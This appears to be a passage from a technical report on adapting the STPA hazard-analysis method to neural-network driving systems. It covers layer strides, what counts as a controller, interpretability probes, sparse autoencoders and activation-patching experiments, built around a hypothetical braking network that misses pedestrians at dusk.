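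Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, tried this on MobileNet V2, a small network for recognising images. They replaced its 3×3 kernels with 13×13 ones and retrained it with and without shortcuts. A shortcut is a connection that adds a layer's input to its output. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test in which a network names the main object in a photograph.

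| | 3×3 kernels | 13×13 kernels |
|---|---|---|
| With shortcuts | 71.76% | 72.53% |
| Without shortcuts | 68.67% | 53.98% |

Larger kernels improved the network slightly when it had shortcuts but made it much worse when it didn't. Ding and colleagues observed that a network with large kernels and no shortcuts has difficulty capturing local detail. The benefit was larger on Cityscapes, where the network must label every pixel in street scenes. The score there rose from 72.31 to 75.67, and to 76.60 when a small kernel ran in parallel during training. *Scaling Up Your Kernels* (2024), a later study of the same kind of design, also reports that larger kernels can improve performance.

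So the footnote is wrong as a general rule, although oversized kernels sometimes do hurt. Ding and colleagues mention an earlier network whose accuracy fell from 75.7% to 68.4% when its window grew to cover the whole grid. The dependence on shortcuts matters more to an analyst than the average effect. The same 13×13 kernel improves one network and severely harms another, and an analyst can't tell which will happen by examining the layer alone. A worksheet that goes through the layers one at a time would therefore miss this dependence.

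### A pedestrian narrower than one cell

The concern about stride is better founded. Suppose that the braking network is convolutional and that its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The size of an object in the image is:

size in pixels = focal length × real size ÷ distance

A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide, standing 60 metres away, is therefore about 28 pixels tall and 8 pixels wide. Each layer with a stride of 2 halves the grid in both directions, so five of them give a total stride of 2⁵ = 32. The pedestrian then covers less than one cell of the final grid. (The camera, the distance and the strides are illustrative.)

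| Total stride | Pedestrian's height in cells | Pedestrian's width in cells |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 0.9 | 0.26 |

Experience with real pedestrian detectors is consistent with this. In *CityPersons*, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) adapted Faster R-CNN, a general object detector, to find pedestrians who were typically 80 pixels tall and 40 wide. They argued that a stride of 16 was too coarse for such narrow objects. Removing one layer reduced the stride to 8, and the miss rate fell from 11.37% to 10.27%, about a tenth of the total improvement from their five changes. Doubling the size of the input image gained more than three times as much. Zhang and colleagues attribute that gain to a better match with the images on which the network was first trained, although a larger image also spreads each pedestrian over more cells, as a smaller stride does.

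The calculation suggests that the braking network may lose the detail it needs, but doesn't prove it, because each cell holds many numbers, one for each pattern the layer computes at that position. These numbers can record what lies where inside the cell. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier that discards nothing until its last step. It shrinks an image of 224×224 pixels to a grid of 7×7 cells, a factor of 32 in each direction, and it can recover the original image from that grid. In the version that keeps the same quantity of numbers throughout, each cell holds 3,072 of them, exactly as many as the colour values in a 32×32 patch of the image.

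That version named the wrong object in 26.7% of test images, against 24.7% for an ordinary network of similar size. Another version, with about seven times as many weights as the ordinary network, matched its error rate and also discarded nothing. Jacobsen and colleagues had to design the network specially so that it discarded nothing, and they note that the layers of common networks make the image difficult to recover. The braking network is therefore likely to lose some information about the image. Whether it loses the pedestrian depends on its weights.

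The network's stride was the same at noon, when the car stopped, so a coarse grid can't fully explain the dusk case. It might still contribute if detecting a faint pedestrian takes more cells than detecting a clear one.

### An older method that asks less of a layer

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) presented HILLS, a predecessor of DeepSTPA's view of layers, in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. HAZOP (Hazard and Operability Analysis) comes from the chemical industry. A team divides a plant into nodes, each with a function, and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to find ways a node could depart from its intended behaviour. HILLS does this at three levels: the whole system, the development of the model, and the inside of the model. In a network of up to five layers, each layer is a node. In a larger network, a node is a functional block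 that may contain many layers.

The team applied HILLS to an underwater robot that uses a neural network to process camera images and find its dock. They listed faults inside the network, such as an unsuitable pooling layer (pooling condenses a grid by summarising neighbouring cells). This fault would lose image information, so they proposed choosing another type of pooling or asking whether the network needs pooling at all. Many of the entries are broad, such as advising deeper layers when the network extracts features imprecisely, or requiring the kernel size to match the size of the dataset.

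HAZOP suits layers better than STPA does, because a HAZOP node, such as a pipe or a pooling layer, needs a function but doesn't have to make decisions. HILLS calls the problems it finds inside a model "latent-hazards" because they can't cause harm directly. DeepSTPA adopted four of the HILLS guide words ("wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed") as types of unsafe control action, which led to the problem with UCA-4. HILLS also sensibly lets a team stop at the level of the system or its development, where remedies are usually easier, if it has dealt with every hazard it found.

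### Modules with named jobs

Other researchers divide the network into larger parts. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a highway driving function that steers, accelerates and brakes by itself while a driver stands ready to take over. It limits the method to modular end-to-end networks, in which perception, navigation and planning are trained together but remain separate parts with explicit interfaces. The method does not cover networks that turn sensor data into driving commands without such parts.

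Like DeepSTPA, UniSTPA follows the system through its development, which it divides into five stages from information gathering to deployment. Kou and colleagues list 14 representative unsafe control actions and work out causal scenarios for six of them.

| Unsafe control action | Causal scenarios | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient detection of small obstacles on the road | Too few examples in the training data; poor labelling; an architecture that extracts small moving objects badly | A dedicated dataset; feature extraction at several scales |
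| Inaccurate prediction of other vehicles' lane changes | Too few complex lane changes in the data; a model too simple to catch early signs; delays between modules; training that gives lane changes too little weight | Faster sharing of information between modules; a redesigned training objective |
| No prompt to the driver when the car leaves its permitted conditions | Insensitive monitoring; slow communication; badly chosen thresholds; prompts that are hard to notice at speed | Better monitoring; clearer prompts |

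The delay between modules is the best item here because it has a location, an engineer can measure it by timing messages at the interface, and it leads to a requirement that more training data would not satisfy. An analyst who treated the network as a closed unit could easily have overlooked it. Engineers can also attach monitors to the explicit interfaces, and Kou and colleagues propose separate ones for the quality of perception and for the planned path. Depending on what these detect, the car could ask the driver to take over, reduce its performance or shut the function down.

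Other entries have the same weakness as UCA-4. Kou and colleagues give "perception module training" as the control action behind obstacles missed on the road, but training is a task developers perform, not something that happens during driving. They classify the inaccurate prediction as a mistimed action, although they don't describe anything in it as early or late. They say their analysis reaches the model's internal layers, but the tables stop at modules, apart from general remarks about architecture. They also report no experiment that traces a failure to one of the listed causes.

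*AV-SLAF* (Lyu, Kou and colleagues, 2025) models the logic inside the modules of self-driving port vehicles. It combines STPA with cause trees, diagrams that branch from a problem to its possible causes. The analysis produced a partial cause tree for the planning and control module and 84 pairs, each matching a performance limitation with a condition that triggers it. This pairing is worth adopting because it forces the analyst to explain why a permanent weakness causes trouble only some of the time.

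### When a part counts as a controller

The *STPA Handbook* describes control as making "purposeful decisions to achieve goals", which usually involves supervising something and stepping in when necessary. Influence isn't enough, so a high temperature reading that causes a computer to start a fan is still feedback. By the same reasoning, a layer doesn't control the next layer just because its numbers affect it.

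A part of a network counts as a controller if it has its own responsibility, receives feedback about what its outputs did, and selects among different actions. Selecting can't require free will, since an airliner's brake unit is a controller and only follows its program. But the selection has to be among actions, and a layer's outputs are information for the next layer. STPA diagrams already have a category for such signals, which are neither commands nor feedback.

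| Part | Responsibility of its own | Feedback while driving | Selects among actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer | None that anyone assigned | None in a network that runs one way | No |
| Perception module | Report what is around the car | Usually none | No, it supplies information |
| Planning module | Choose a safe path | Yes, through later sensor data | Yes |
| Whole braking network | Brake for people in the path | Yes, through later images | Yes |

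A layer receives something like feedback during training, when the training program works backwards from the error to adjust each layer's weights. But the training program is the controller in that loop, because it issues the adjustments, receives the resulting error and has a goal set by developers. The layer is part of what it controls. This relationship belongs in DeepSTPA's development loops.

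### Modular networks, single networks and transformers

A planning module passes the test most easily. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes one whose responsibility is to produce a timed series of points for the car to follow. The paper also specifies the module's inputs, which are the predicted movements of other road users, the car's position and a map. An analyst can write an unsafe control action for such a module in the usual way, for example "the module plans a path through a crossing while a pedestrian is on it".

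Perception modules normally act as sensors, so their errors belong under feedback to the planner. *Perception in Plan* (2025) describes an exception, in which the planner extends its path one point at a time. At each step, it directs perception to the relevant part of the scene and receives the result before continuing. In the paper's comparison, this version performed better than one that processed all the points at once. This design comes closest to a complete control loop inside a driving network, and the usual STPA questions make sense there, such as whether the planner might fail to direct perception to the kerb, or do so too late.

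A module's name describes the job its designers intended, but training adjusts all the modules together, so the planner may learn to ignore one of them. *MAP* (2025) disabled the outputs of several modules in a driving network, and planning became only marginally worse. The paper suggests that the network may never have used those outputs effectively. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) set a planner's inputs to zero one at a time and found that the effects varied widely. Without guidance about where the car was heading, the driving score fell from 95.30 to 20.64 in one test and 32.64 in another, while removing the record of past speeds made little difference.

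An analyst should therefore check that a module's output affects the driving before giving the module a box and a responsibility. An average score can mislead, since a module that hardly matters on an empty road may matter a lot when somebody steps off the kerb. *MAP* describes plans to restore some of the modules to improve collision avoidance.

A single end-to-end network has no named parts to check. Its layers are visible, but one function may extend over many of them, so analysts usually divide the network's behaviour instead. Senczyszyn and colleagues divided a drone's behaviour by mission phase. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) organises the hazards of the driving model SimLingo by what the system should do and the situations it will meet.

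Tests of a network's behavior can support such a division. *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested seven end-to-end driving models with realistic simulated pedestrians who moved dangerously. The average driving score fell from 88.8 to 47.4. One model's score for avoiding collisions dropped from 99.0 to 86.2, while its score for staying on the drivable surface barely changed, from 99.9 to 99.8. An analyst can write separate scenarios for avoiding collisions and staying on the road without knowing which layers perform each function.

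Transformers make layer boundaries harder to interpret. Their layers use attention, which calculates for each input how much every part of the image should contribute to every other part. An attention layer has no responsibility of its own and receives no feedback about the results while the car is driving, even though this calculation resembles a choice more than applying a fixed kernel does. Information from a distant part of the image can arrive in a single step, so the path a detail takes may differ from one image to the next.

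Transformers also depend on shortcuts. Ding and colleagues cite a finding that without shortcuts, attention layers blur their inputs together as the network gets deeper. They describe a network with shortcuts as resembling many networks that view the image at different scales. A detail missing from one layer's calculation may still reach later layers through a shortcut. This weakens any scenario of the form "layer 12 lost the pedestrian", both in transformers and in convolutional networks with shortcuts.

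### What layers are still good for

The best reason to analyse layers is that engineers can change them. When Zhang and colleagues removed one layer, the network missed fewer pedestrians. An analyst who does the stride calculation during design can propose a measurable rule before training, for instance that a pedestrian at the greatest required distance must be at least one cell wide. For the car described earlier, that means a total stride of 8 at 60 metres. The drawback is that the grid has 16 times as many cells as it would at a stride of 32, which a team can weigh against the distance at which the car has to begin braking.

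STPA is also fairly tolerant of imperfect diagrams. The *STPA Handbook* advises that mistakes about what controls what seldom affect the results much, because the team will still examine a command mislabelled as feedback when it looks for bad feedback. An analyst who wrongly treats a layer as a controller might still ask what would happen if its output were missing or too weak, and discover a real problem. But this assumes that the team knows what each signal means. Engineers know what it means for a wheel speed to be wrong, but they can't say what a wrong output from layer 12 is until they have found out what that output represents.

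The braking network has no modules, so the analyst can keep it as a single controller in the diagram and record kernel sizes, strides and pooling as decisions by its developers. The layers are still useful places to take measurements. If the noon and dusk images produce similar activations in the early layers and very different ones in the later layers, the team knows roughly where to start looking.

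## Matching STPA's categories to a network's internal states

An analyst who records thousands of activations from the dusk image still has to decide which of them, if any, amount to a belief about the road. Thomas describes a generic controller whose parts the analyst can look for. Designers build those parts into a brake computer deliberately, but in a trained network the analyst has to find a counterpart for each one and justify the match.

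### What would count as each part

The process model matters most because an error in it can make a sound decision rule dangerous. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) points out that the decision-making part of a self-driving system must treat its model of the surroundings as true, because it has no other source to check the model against. The paper uses the term "Hazardous Internal System State" for a model that differs significantly from reality. The difference has to be significant because every model simplifies the world and lags slightly behind it. In the braking network, an example would be a pedestrian feature at zero while somebody is in the road.

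The team should check two things before calling a pattern of activations a belief. First, a probe should read the fact more accurately from the activations than a similar probe can from the raw image. Otherwise, the probe, rather than the network, may be doing the recognising. Second, changing the pattern should change the command. If it doesn't, the network isn't using the information in the pattern to produce the command.

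Interpretation is then the computation that forms the state, and the control algorithm is the computation that leads from the state to the output. A mode is a state that changes the effect of other states. Responsibilities are the goals that training instilled, which may differ from what the designers wanted. They are the hardest part to locate and need not be in any one place.

The table applies this to the braking network, using the features p (pedestrian) and d (darkness) from the hypothetical networks A and B.

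| Part of the controller | Counterpart in a trained network | In the braking network | What could go wrong at dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process model | A state that a probe can read and the output depends on | The pedestrian feature, p | p is 0 with a pedestrian in the path, as in network A |
| Interpretation | The computation that forms this state | The layers that turn pixels into p | The weights need strong contrast, so a faint outline leaves p at 0 |
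| Control algorithm | The computation from the state to the output | The calculation of the two scores, and the choice of the higher one | Darkness cancels the effect of p, as in network B |
| Responsibilities | Goals that training instilled | Brake for people and avoid needless braking | Avoiding needless braking counts for too much |
| Modes | A state that changes the effect of other states | The darkness feature, d | d reaches 1 while there is still enough light to see by |

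Thomas provides fill-in-the-blank sentences for each part, and they also work for a network. One of his templates for interpretation describes a controller that treats a signal as an indicator of something and therefore underestimates something else. An analyst could write, "In low light, the network interprets a faint upright outline as a shadow, and so underestimates the chance that a pedestrian is present." An engineer can test this by showing the network faint outlines and reading p.

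His prompts about beliefs that update too late or stop updating too soon do not apply here, because the braking network retains no information from one image to the next.

### Evidence from games and orbits

The best-known early evidence that networks form such states comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer to continue lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Probes could still read the positions of the discs from its activations. When the team altered the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to suit it, so the state passed both checks.

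The simplest probes had done poorly at distinguishing black discs from white ones. Later in 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that simple probes worked well if they distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's. The network encoded the information, but in terms the first team had not tried. Similarly, a failed probe for "pedestrian" might mean only that the braking network uses a different concept, such as "something upright that moves".

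A model can predict accurately without having learned the world model that people would expect. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the movements of planets well. They then trained it further, on a small amount of data, to output the force acting on each planet. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have done this easily, but this one's answers implied a law of gravity that bore no resemblance to Newton's. They also trained Othello models to output the board. The models got some squares wrong, but the wrong board often allowed the same next moves as the real one.

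This suggests that training produces the distinctions a task needs and may omit others. A braking network has to distinguish things to brake for from things to ignore, and it could do that without separating pedestrians from cyclists or deer. An analyst who labels the resulting feature "pedestrian" will write requirements about pedestrians for a state that also represents other things to brake for.

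Planning is harder to place in the generic controller. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no model of the game for trying out moves in advance. The team probed for concepts a planner would need, followed plans as they formed in the activations, and confirmed through interventions that the plans affected the agent's actions. Planning emerged during training together with an ability to benefit from extra computing time. The agent's method resembled a search that works forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal at the same time.

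A plan is something like a decision that the agent has made but not yet carried out, so it is distinct from the agent's beliefs about where the boxes are and from its rule for choosing moves. An agent could have accurate beliefs and still hold a bad plan, so a team analysing a planning network should add the plan to its list of parts. The plan fits STPA's existing classification under the controller's current state, although Thomas's examples there are modes and faults.

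### Late beliefs in driving networks

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked for internal representations of other vehicles in three driving models. One imitates recorded drivers, one was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, and one, called SMART, predicts the movements of many vehicles together. All three receive vehicle positions and a map instead of camera images, so the study doesn't show how a network interprets pixels.

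The team divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide, and trained probes to read which square a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. As the first of the two checks, they subtracted the score of a probe trained on the raw input. The probes could read more from the trained networks than from the raw input, but mostly for simple behaviour such as driving straight. With more training data, the models became better at ignoring distant vehicles, but they still attended to nearby vehicles that were moving away as well as those approaching.

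A clearer fault appeared just before collisions. In the model trained by imitation, the signal for the other vehicle stayed weak and diffuse until the last second before impact, which Jeon and colleagues consider too late to avoid the crash. The model trained by reinforcement learning showed a similar pattern, but there is little data because it rarely crashed. In Thomas's terms, the process model updated too late. However, the team compared the signal with the model's average over whole episodes, not with what could have been predicted from the input at that moment. The same pattern would appear if the other vehicle swerved without warning, in which case the fault would lie outside the controller.

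To see whether the car's own plan depended on these beliefs, the team changed the activations that represented another vehicle's future position. They then used a probe to read where the model planned to go.

| Model | Cases | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded drivers | 59 | 36 (61%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 58 | 37 (64%) |
| SMART | 64 | 40 (63%) |

In most of these cases, the team made the model expect another vehicle to cross its path. The team corrected a real mistake in only 34 of the 181 cases. The beliefs often influenced the plan, but in more than a third of cases the plan did not change. The plan also sometimes stayed roughly right when the prediction was imperfect. The team measured the plan with a probe but did not measure the resulting driving, so the last link, from plan to control action, is untested.

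The squares are also too coarse for the dusk case, because a pedestrian who steps off the kerb into the car's path will usually stay in the same 12.5-metre square. A team applying the method to the braking network would need a finer grid or a yes-or-no probe for "somebody is in the path".

Jeon and colleagues also removed every other vehicle from the simulation, which should have made driving easier. Instead, the models left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, though performance dropped less in models trained on more data. The team concludes that the models partly rely on other vehicles in a spurious way. The models may have used traffic as a clue to where the road goes. If so, an analyst would classify the cause as faulty interpretation, because the models were inferring the road's path from the wrong evidence.

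### Readable states that have no effect

A feature can be strong without affecting the output. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, examined two models that score possible paths for a car and choose the best. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a learned dictionary:

x ≈ Dz

Here x is the list of activations, D is the dictionary of patterns, and z records how strongly each pattern is present. Most entries in z are zero. Researchers treat each pattern as a candidate feature.

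Motzkus and Bernhard ranked the features in one scene by activation strength and by contribution to the chosen path. The two rankings differed considerably. A feature for the yellow road markings found at left turns was strongly active, but it contributed negatively to the chosen path because that path went straight. An analyst who looked only at activation strength would know which features the network had detected, but not how they affected its decision.

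In the model called iPad, removing the rear camera's images entirely left the features unchanged. STPA counts ignoring correct feedback as a fault in the controller itself. In this case, an engineer could find the fault without examining the network's internals, by blanking the camera and comparing the outputs.

Other results suggest that a network may use only some of the information it holds. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a planner with a single camera. They then trained a small additional network, which took the extracted features as input, to help select the path. It reduced the selection error by 3.44% and did better than an equivalent network without those features. The planner's activations thus contained useful information that its own selection had not fully used, although the improvement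 is small.

### Networks without a separate belief

A purely reactive network may have no process model. Suppose that a third hypothetical network, C, computes its brake score directly from the sum of dozens of weak cues, such as a vertical edge or a pale patch at face height. At dusk, every cue weakens a little and the total is too low to trigger braking. No internal state represents a pedestrian, and the nearest thing to a belief is the brake score. The analyst should leave the process model blank and describe the fault as a response that weakens as contrast falls.

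External tests may not reveal whether a network is like this. Panda (2026), in *What Do They See?*, removed objects from images of 210 driving scenes and measured how the planned path of a model called Alpamayo 1 changed. Vehicles and pedestrians in the car's path had the most influence, and traffic lights mattered more than their small size in the image would suggest. These results are reassuring, but network C would also respond to the removal of a pedestrian at noon. Panda raises the same doubt, asking whether the model represents a scene as separate objects at all, and investigates it by comparing the activations before and after each removal.

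Belief and decision can also share the same activations. SMART predicts every vehicle in the same way and has no designated car of its own, so Jeon and colleagues had to choose one. If such a model drives a car, its prediction of what that car will do becomes the command, so a mistaken prediction is also a bad decision.

The other model that Motzkus and Bernhard studied, GTRS, has separate outputs for qualities such as avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and obeying traffic lights. Its features come just before the scoring, but the model computes them again for each path it considers, so the line between beliefs and decisions is less clear than that order suggests. Features for "car ahead" had much more influence on the collision scores when the path was likely to end in a crash. An STPA process model, by contrast, describes the road, which is the same whichever path the car takes. A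 record of such a state should therefore include the path under consideration.

The "car ahead" features influenced every output, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that the model learned to associate a stopping car with a red light. That association usually helps, but it could fail if the car in front runs a red light. The analyst could then describe the fault either as a wrong belief about the light or as a bad rule for scoring.

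Network B has the same ambiguity. Its brake score depends on f(p − d), and the table lists the subtraction under the control algorithm because the network recognises the pedestrian but doesn't brake in the dark. The subtraction could also be interpretation, since discounting a doubtful sighting in poor light is a reasonable way to form a belief. A second output, such as a horn, might show which description is right. If the horn also depended on p − d, the discounted value would be a belief that both outputs share. If it depended on p alone, the discount would belong to the braking decision. The network has no horn, but the repair is the same under both descriptions, so the team can choose either.

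### A decision rule that nobody wrote

The *STPA Handbook* distinguishes between a rule that was wrong from the start and a good rule that programmers implemented badly. A team can use this distinction to decide whether to change the specification or the code. Molloy and McDermid note that machine learning is a challenge for classical safety engineering because developers do not explicitly specify or implement what it produces. A team does specify the training data and the objective, so it can partly preserve the distinction by treating these as the specification and the trained weights as the implementation.

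Suppose that network B's pedestrian feature responded to 1,000 dark images during training, of which 980 showed shadows and 20 showed people. If every error counts equally, relying on the feature in the dark produces 980 errors, and ignoring it produces 20. If training leads the network to ignore the feature, it has done what the objective required, and the specification is at fault. If the team counts each missed pedestrian as 100 errors, ignoring the feature counts as 2,000 errors, and relying on it becomes the better choice.

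But the dark images may contain enough detail to tell people from shadows. In that case, other weights would have made fewer than 20 errors under the original objective, and training failed to find them. The implementation is then flawed too, and the network has both flaws at once. The team can test for this second flaw by retraining from different starting weights or for longer. Finding better weights would prove that the implementation was at fault, but failing to find them would prove very little.

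The Handbook's category for a rule that no longer suits changed conditions is easier to apply to a network, because a team doesn't need to know the rule to compare the training images with the roads where the car now drives.

### Features or single units

All of this assumes the analyst can list a network's internal parts, and researchers disagree about what those parts are. For several years, the common view was that a network's single units, called neurons, are the wrong parts to analyze. Anthropic (2023) argued that many neurons respond to unrelated things, citing one in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

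Suppose, for example, that a pedestrian raises the activations of two units by 1 each, and a shadow raises only the first. Somebody who studies the first unit alone will find that it responds to both pedestrians and shadows, and may conclude that it has no clear meaning, even though the two units together distinguish the cases. According to the theory of superposition, networks can also represent more features than they have units by letting unrelated features overlap. If so, an analyst has to extract the features with something like a sparse autoencoder before listing them.

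In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many jobs that seem unrelated turn out to be extensions of one job. For example, one neuron responded at first to the letters "iy", later to "diy" as well, and eventually to "do it yourself", where "i" and "y" are never side by side. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on the threshold chosen for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

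The essay's closest example to a camera network is InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret until Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to its architecture, which raised the share to 99–100%. Smaller versions used coarser concepts rather than mixing unrelated things. For example, they had one neuron for cars in general instead of several for different kinds. A small braking network might therefore have one unit for everything upright at the roadside.

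*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. These seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron added the name "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The distinction helps STPA separate questions about interpretation (what activates a unit) from questions about the control algorithm (what the unit adds).

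*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion study to Cammarata's essay, tested how many activations a language model needs. Most of the model's neurons are in groups called experts, and only some experts are active for each piece of text. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the active experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that far outweighed the rest, though the team accepts that some have genuinely mixed roles.

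inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This doesn't contradict the claim that individual neurons have clear jobs, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. It does mean that even if every neuron has one job, a person may be unable to follow them all.

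Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running total of activations called the residual stream. Linsefors expects compressed, overlapping features in the residual stream, where space is limited, but not in the neurons inside each layer, where interference would create too much noise. If this is right, the best method depends on where the analyst measures.

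### Keeping a stable list of parts

STPA worksheets refer to parts by name, and reviewers need to find the same parts when they check the work. If an analyst uses extracted features, the list of features depends on the dictionary size the analyst chooses. Motzkus and Bernhard tried several sizes on GTRS. They measured how closely single features matched the car's speed, acceleration and driving command (1 is a perfect match), and how well the model drove when the dictionary's reconstruction replaced the original activations.

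| Features in the dictionary | Most that can be active at once | Match with the car's own state | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 0.71 | 0.485 |
| 256 | 64 | 0.85 | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 0.76 | 0.552 |

The largest dictionary preserved the driving behavior best, but it spread facts such as the car's speed over several features. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the middle size and say that a complete dictionary with a clear meaning for every feature is generally not feasible. A team using their method should store the dictionary with the safety analysis, because training another one may produce different features.

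Single units avoid this problem because the network fixes the length of the list. But the list may be very long, and unexplained units matter more in safety work than in research. If Cammarata's figure held for a braking network with 10,000 units, each with one side to explain, 200 to 400 would remain unexplained, and the cause of the missed pedestrian might not be among the explained units.

The evidence for single units is also weakest in cases like the dusk one. Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more precisely they can describe it. A faint pedestrian may produce faint activations, and an average rise of 2.9% in error could hide a large effect on a few rare images. Nearly all of the 2026 evidence comes from language models. Apart from Cammarata's work on image classifiers, it shows little about what single units do in a network that detects people in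 low light.

A trained tool is probably the better choice for reading one particular fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally outperformed a keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Retraining disrupts both lists, because the new weights may change a unit's function and make the old dictionary obsolete. The facts that matter for safety stay the same, so the team can name its parts after facts taken from the hazard, such as "pedestrian in the path" and "dark", and keep a fixed set of labelled images for each. After every retraining, it fits new probes to the same images and records which activations now carry each fact. The worksheet entries don't change, and if the new probe for a fact fails where the old one worked, the team knows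 which scenarios to reopen.

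## Testing whether an internal state caused the unsafe action

If a probe detects no pedestrian in the network's activations at dusk when one is present, the network's internal state is wrong, but that error may not have caused the car to keep driving. Fading light could weaken the pedestrian feature and also disrupt another part of the network that affects the driving command. To test whether the wrong state caused the command, the team has to change that state and check whether the command changes.

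### Turning a loss scenario into an experiment

Analysts should state the suspected cause as a loss scenario specific enough to be proven wrong, such as "In low light, the network's internal state for pedestrians stays weak, so the car does not brake." If this is right, the state is weaker in failing images than in normal ones, and strengthening it in a failing image makes the car brake. If the network instead recognises the pedestrian but darkness keeps that recognition from triggering the brakes, the state is strong in both kinds of image, and strengthening it has little effect.

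1. Write down the scenario, its rivals and what each predicts.
2. Collect matched pairs of failing and normal images.
3. Read the state in both images of each pair with a probe.
4. Change the state and let the rest of the network run as usual.
5. Measure the margin, which is the "brake" score minus the "do not brake" score.
6. Repeat with new pairs, and with control changes that should have no effect.

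The noon and dusk images used so far are a poor pair because the sky, the shadows and probably the traffic differ as well as the light. A better pair would be two photographs of a dummy pedestrian taken from a parked car, one with a street lamp on and one with it off. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, who built a benchmark for these methods, warn in *MIB* (2025) that the comparison input largely defines the task under study. The street-lamp pair would therefore test the effect of light, while testing the effect of the pedestrian would require photographs with and without the dummy.

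The team also needs more than eight failures. If the network misses 8% of pedestrians at dusk, about 500 images will yield 40 misses. The team can then use 20 to find the state and keep the other 20 to test it.

### Reading, removing, copying and pushing a state

To build a probe, the team records one layer's activations for several hundred labelled images. It fits a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is positive when a pedestrian is in the path and negative otherwise, then tests the probe on images not used in the fitting. Some of the fitting images should be dusk scenes, since a probe fitted only on noon scenes may fail at dusk even when the network doesn't. A complicated probe can memorise its labels, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) notes that researchers never settled how complicated a probe may be. Even a good probe shows only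 a correlation between the activations and the presence of a pedestrian in the path.

Ablation removes a state by setting its activations to zero, to their average, or to values from another image. The choice can affect the test's result. Suppose a unit's activation is 5 with a pedestrian present and 4 on an empty road. Zeroing the unit changes its activation by 5, but the pedestrian accounts for only 1 of that, so the car might behave very differently for reasons unrelated to pedestrians.

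In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model ten questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular city. Comparing them only with random neurons would not have revealed this.

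Activation patching avoids arbitrary values by copying a state that the network produced itself. It is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). The team runs the network on the normal image and saves the activations, then runs it on the failing image to get the margin. It then runs the failing image again, replacing the chosen activations with the saved ones, and the network computes its later layers from the patched state.

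Steering instead adds a direction v to the activations. The team computes v by subtracting the average activations for empty roads from the average for roads with a pedestrian. It then runs the dusk image with h + αv in place of the activations h, raising the strength α in small steps until the car brakes. This shows that v can control the command, but not that the network normally uses v. A large α can also push the activations far outside their usual range.

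### Attribution graphs

All of these techniques require a suspected cause to test. An attribution graph can suggest one by mapping the features that contributed to a single output. To build the graph, researchers often start with transcoders, which are trained to imitate a layer's calculation using only a few active features at a time. For one image, the researchers estimate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, then remove the weak links and study the remaining paths. For the dusk image, the graph might reveal an unsuspected link from a darkness feature to the "brake" score.

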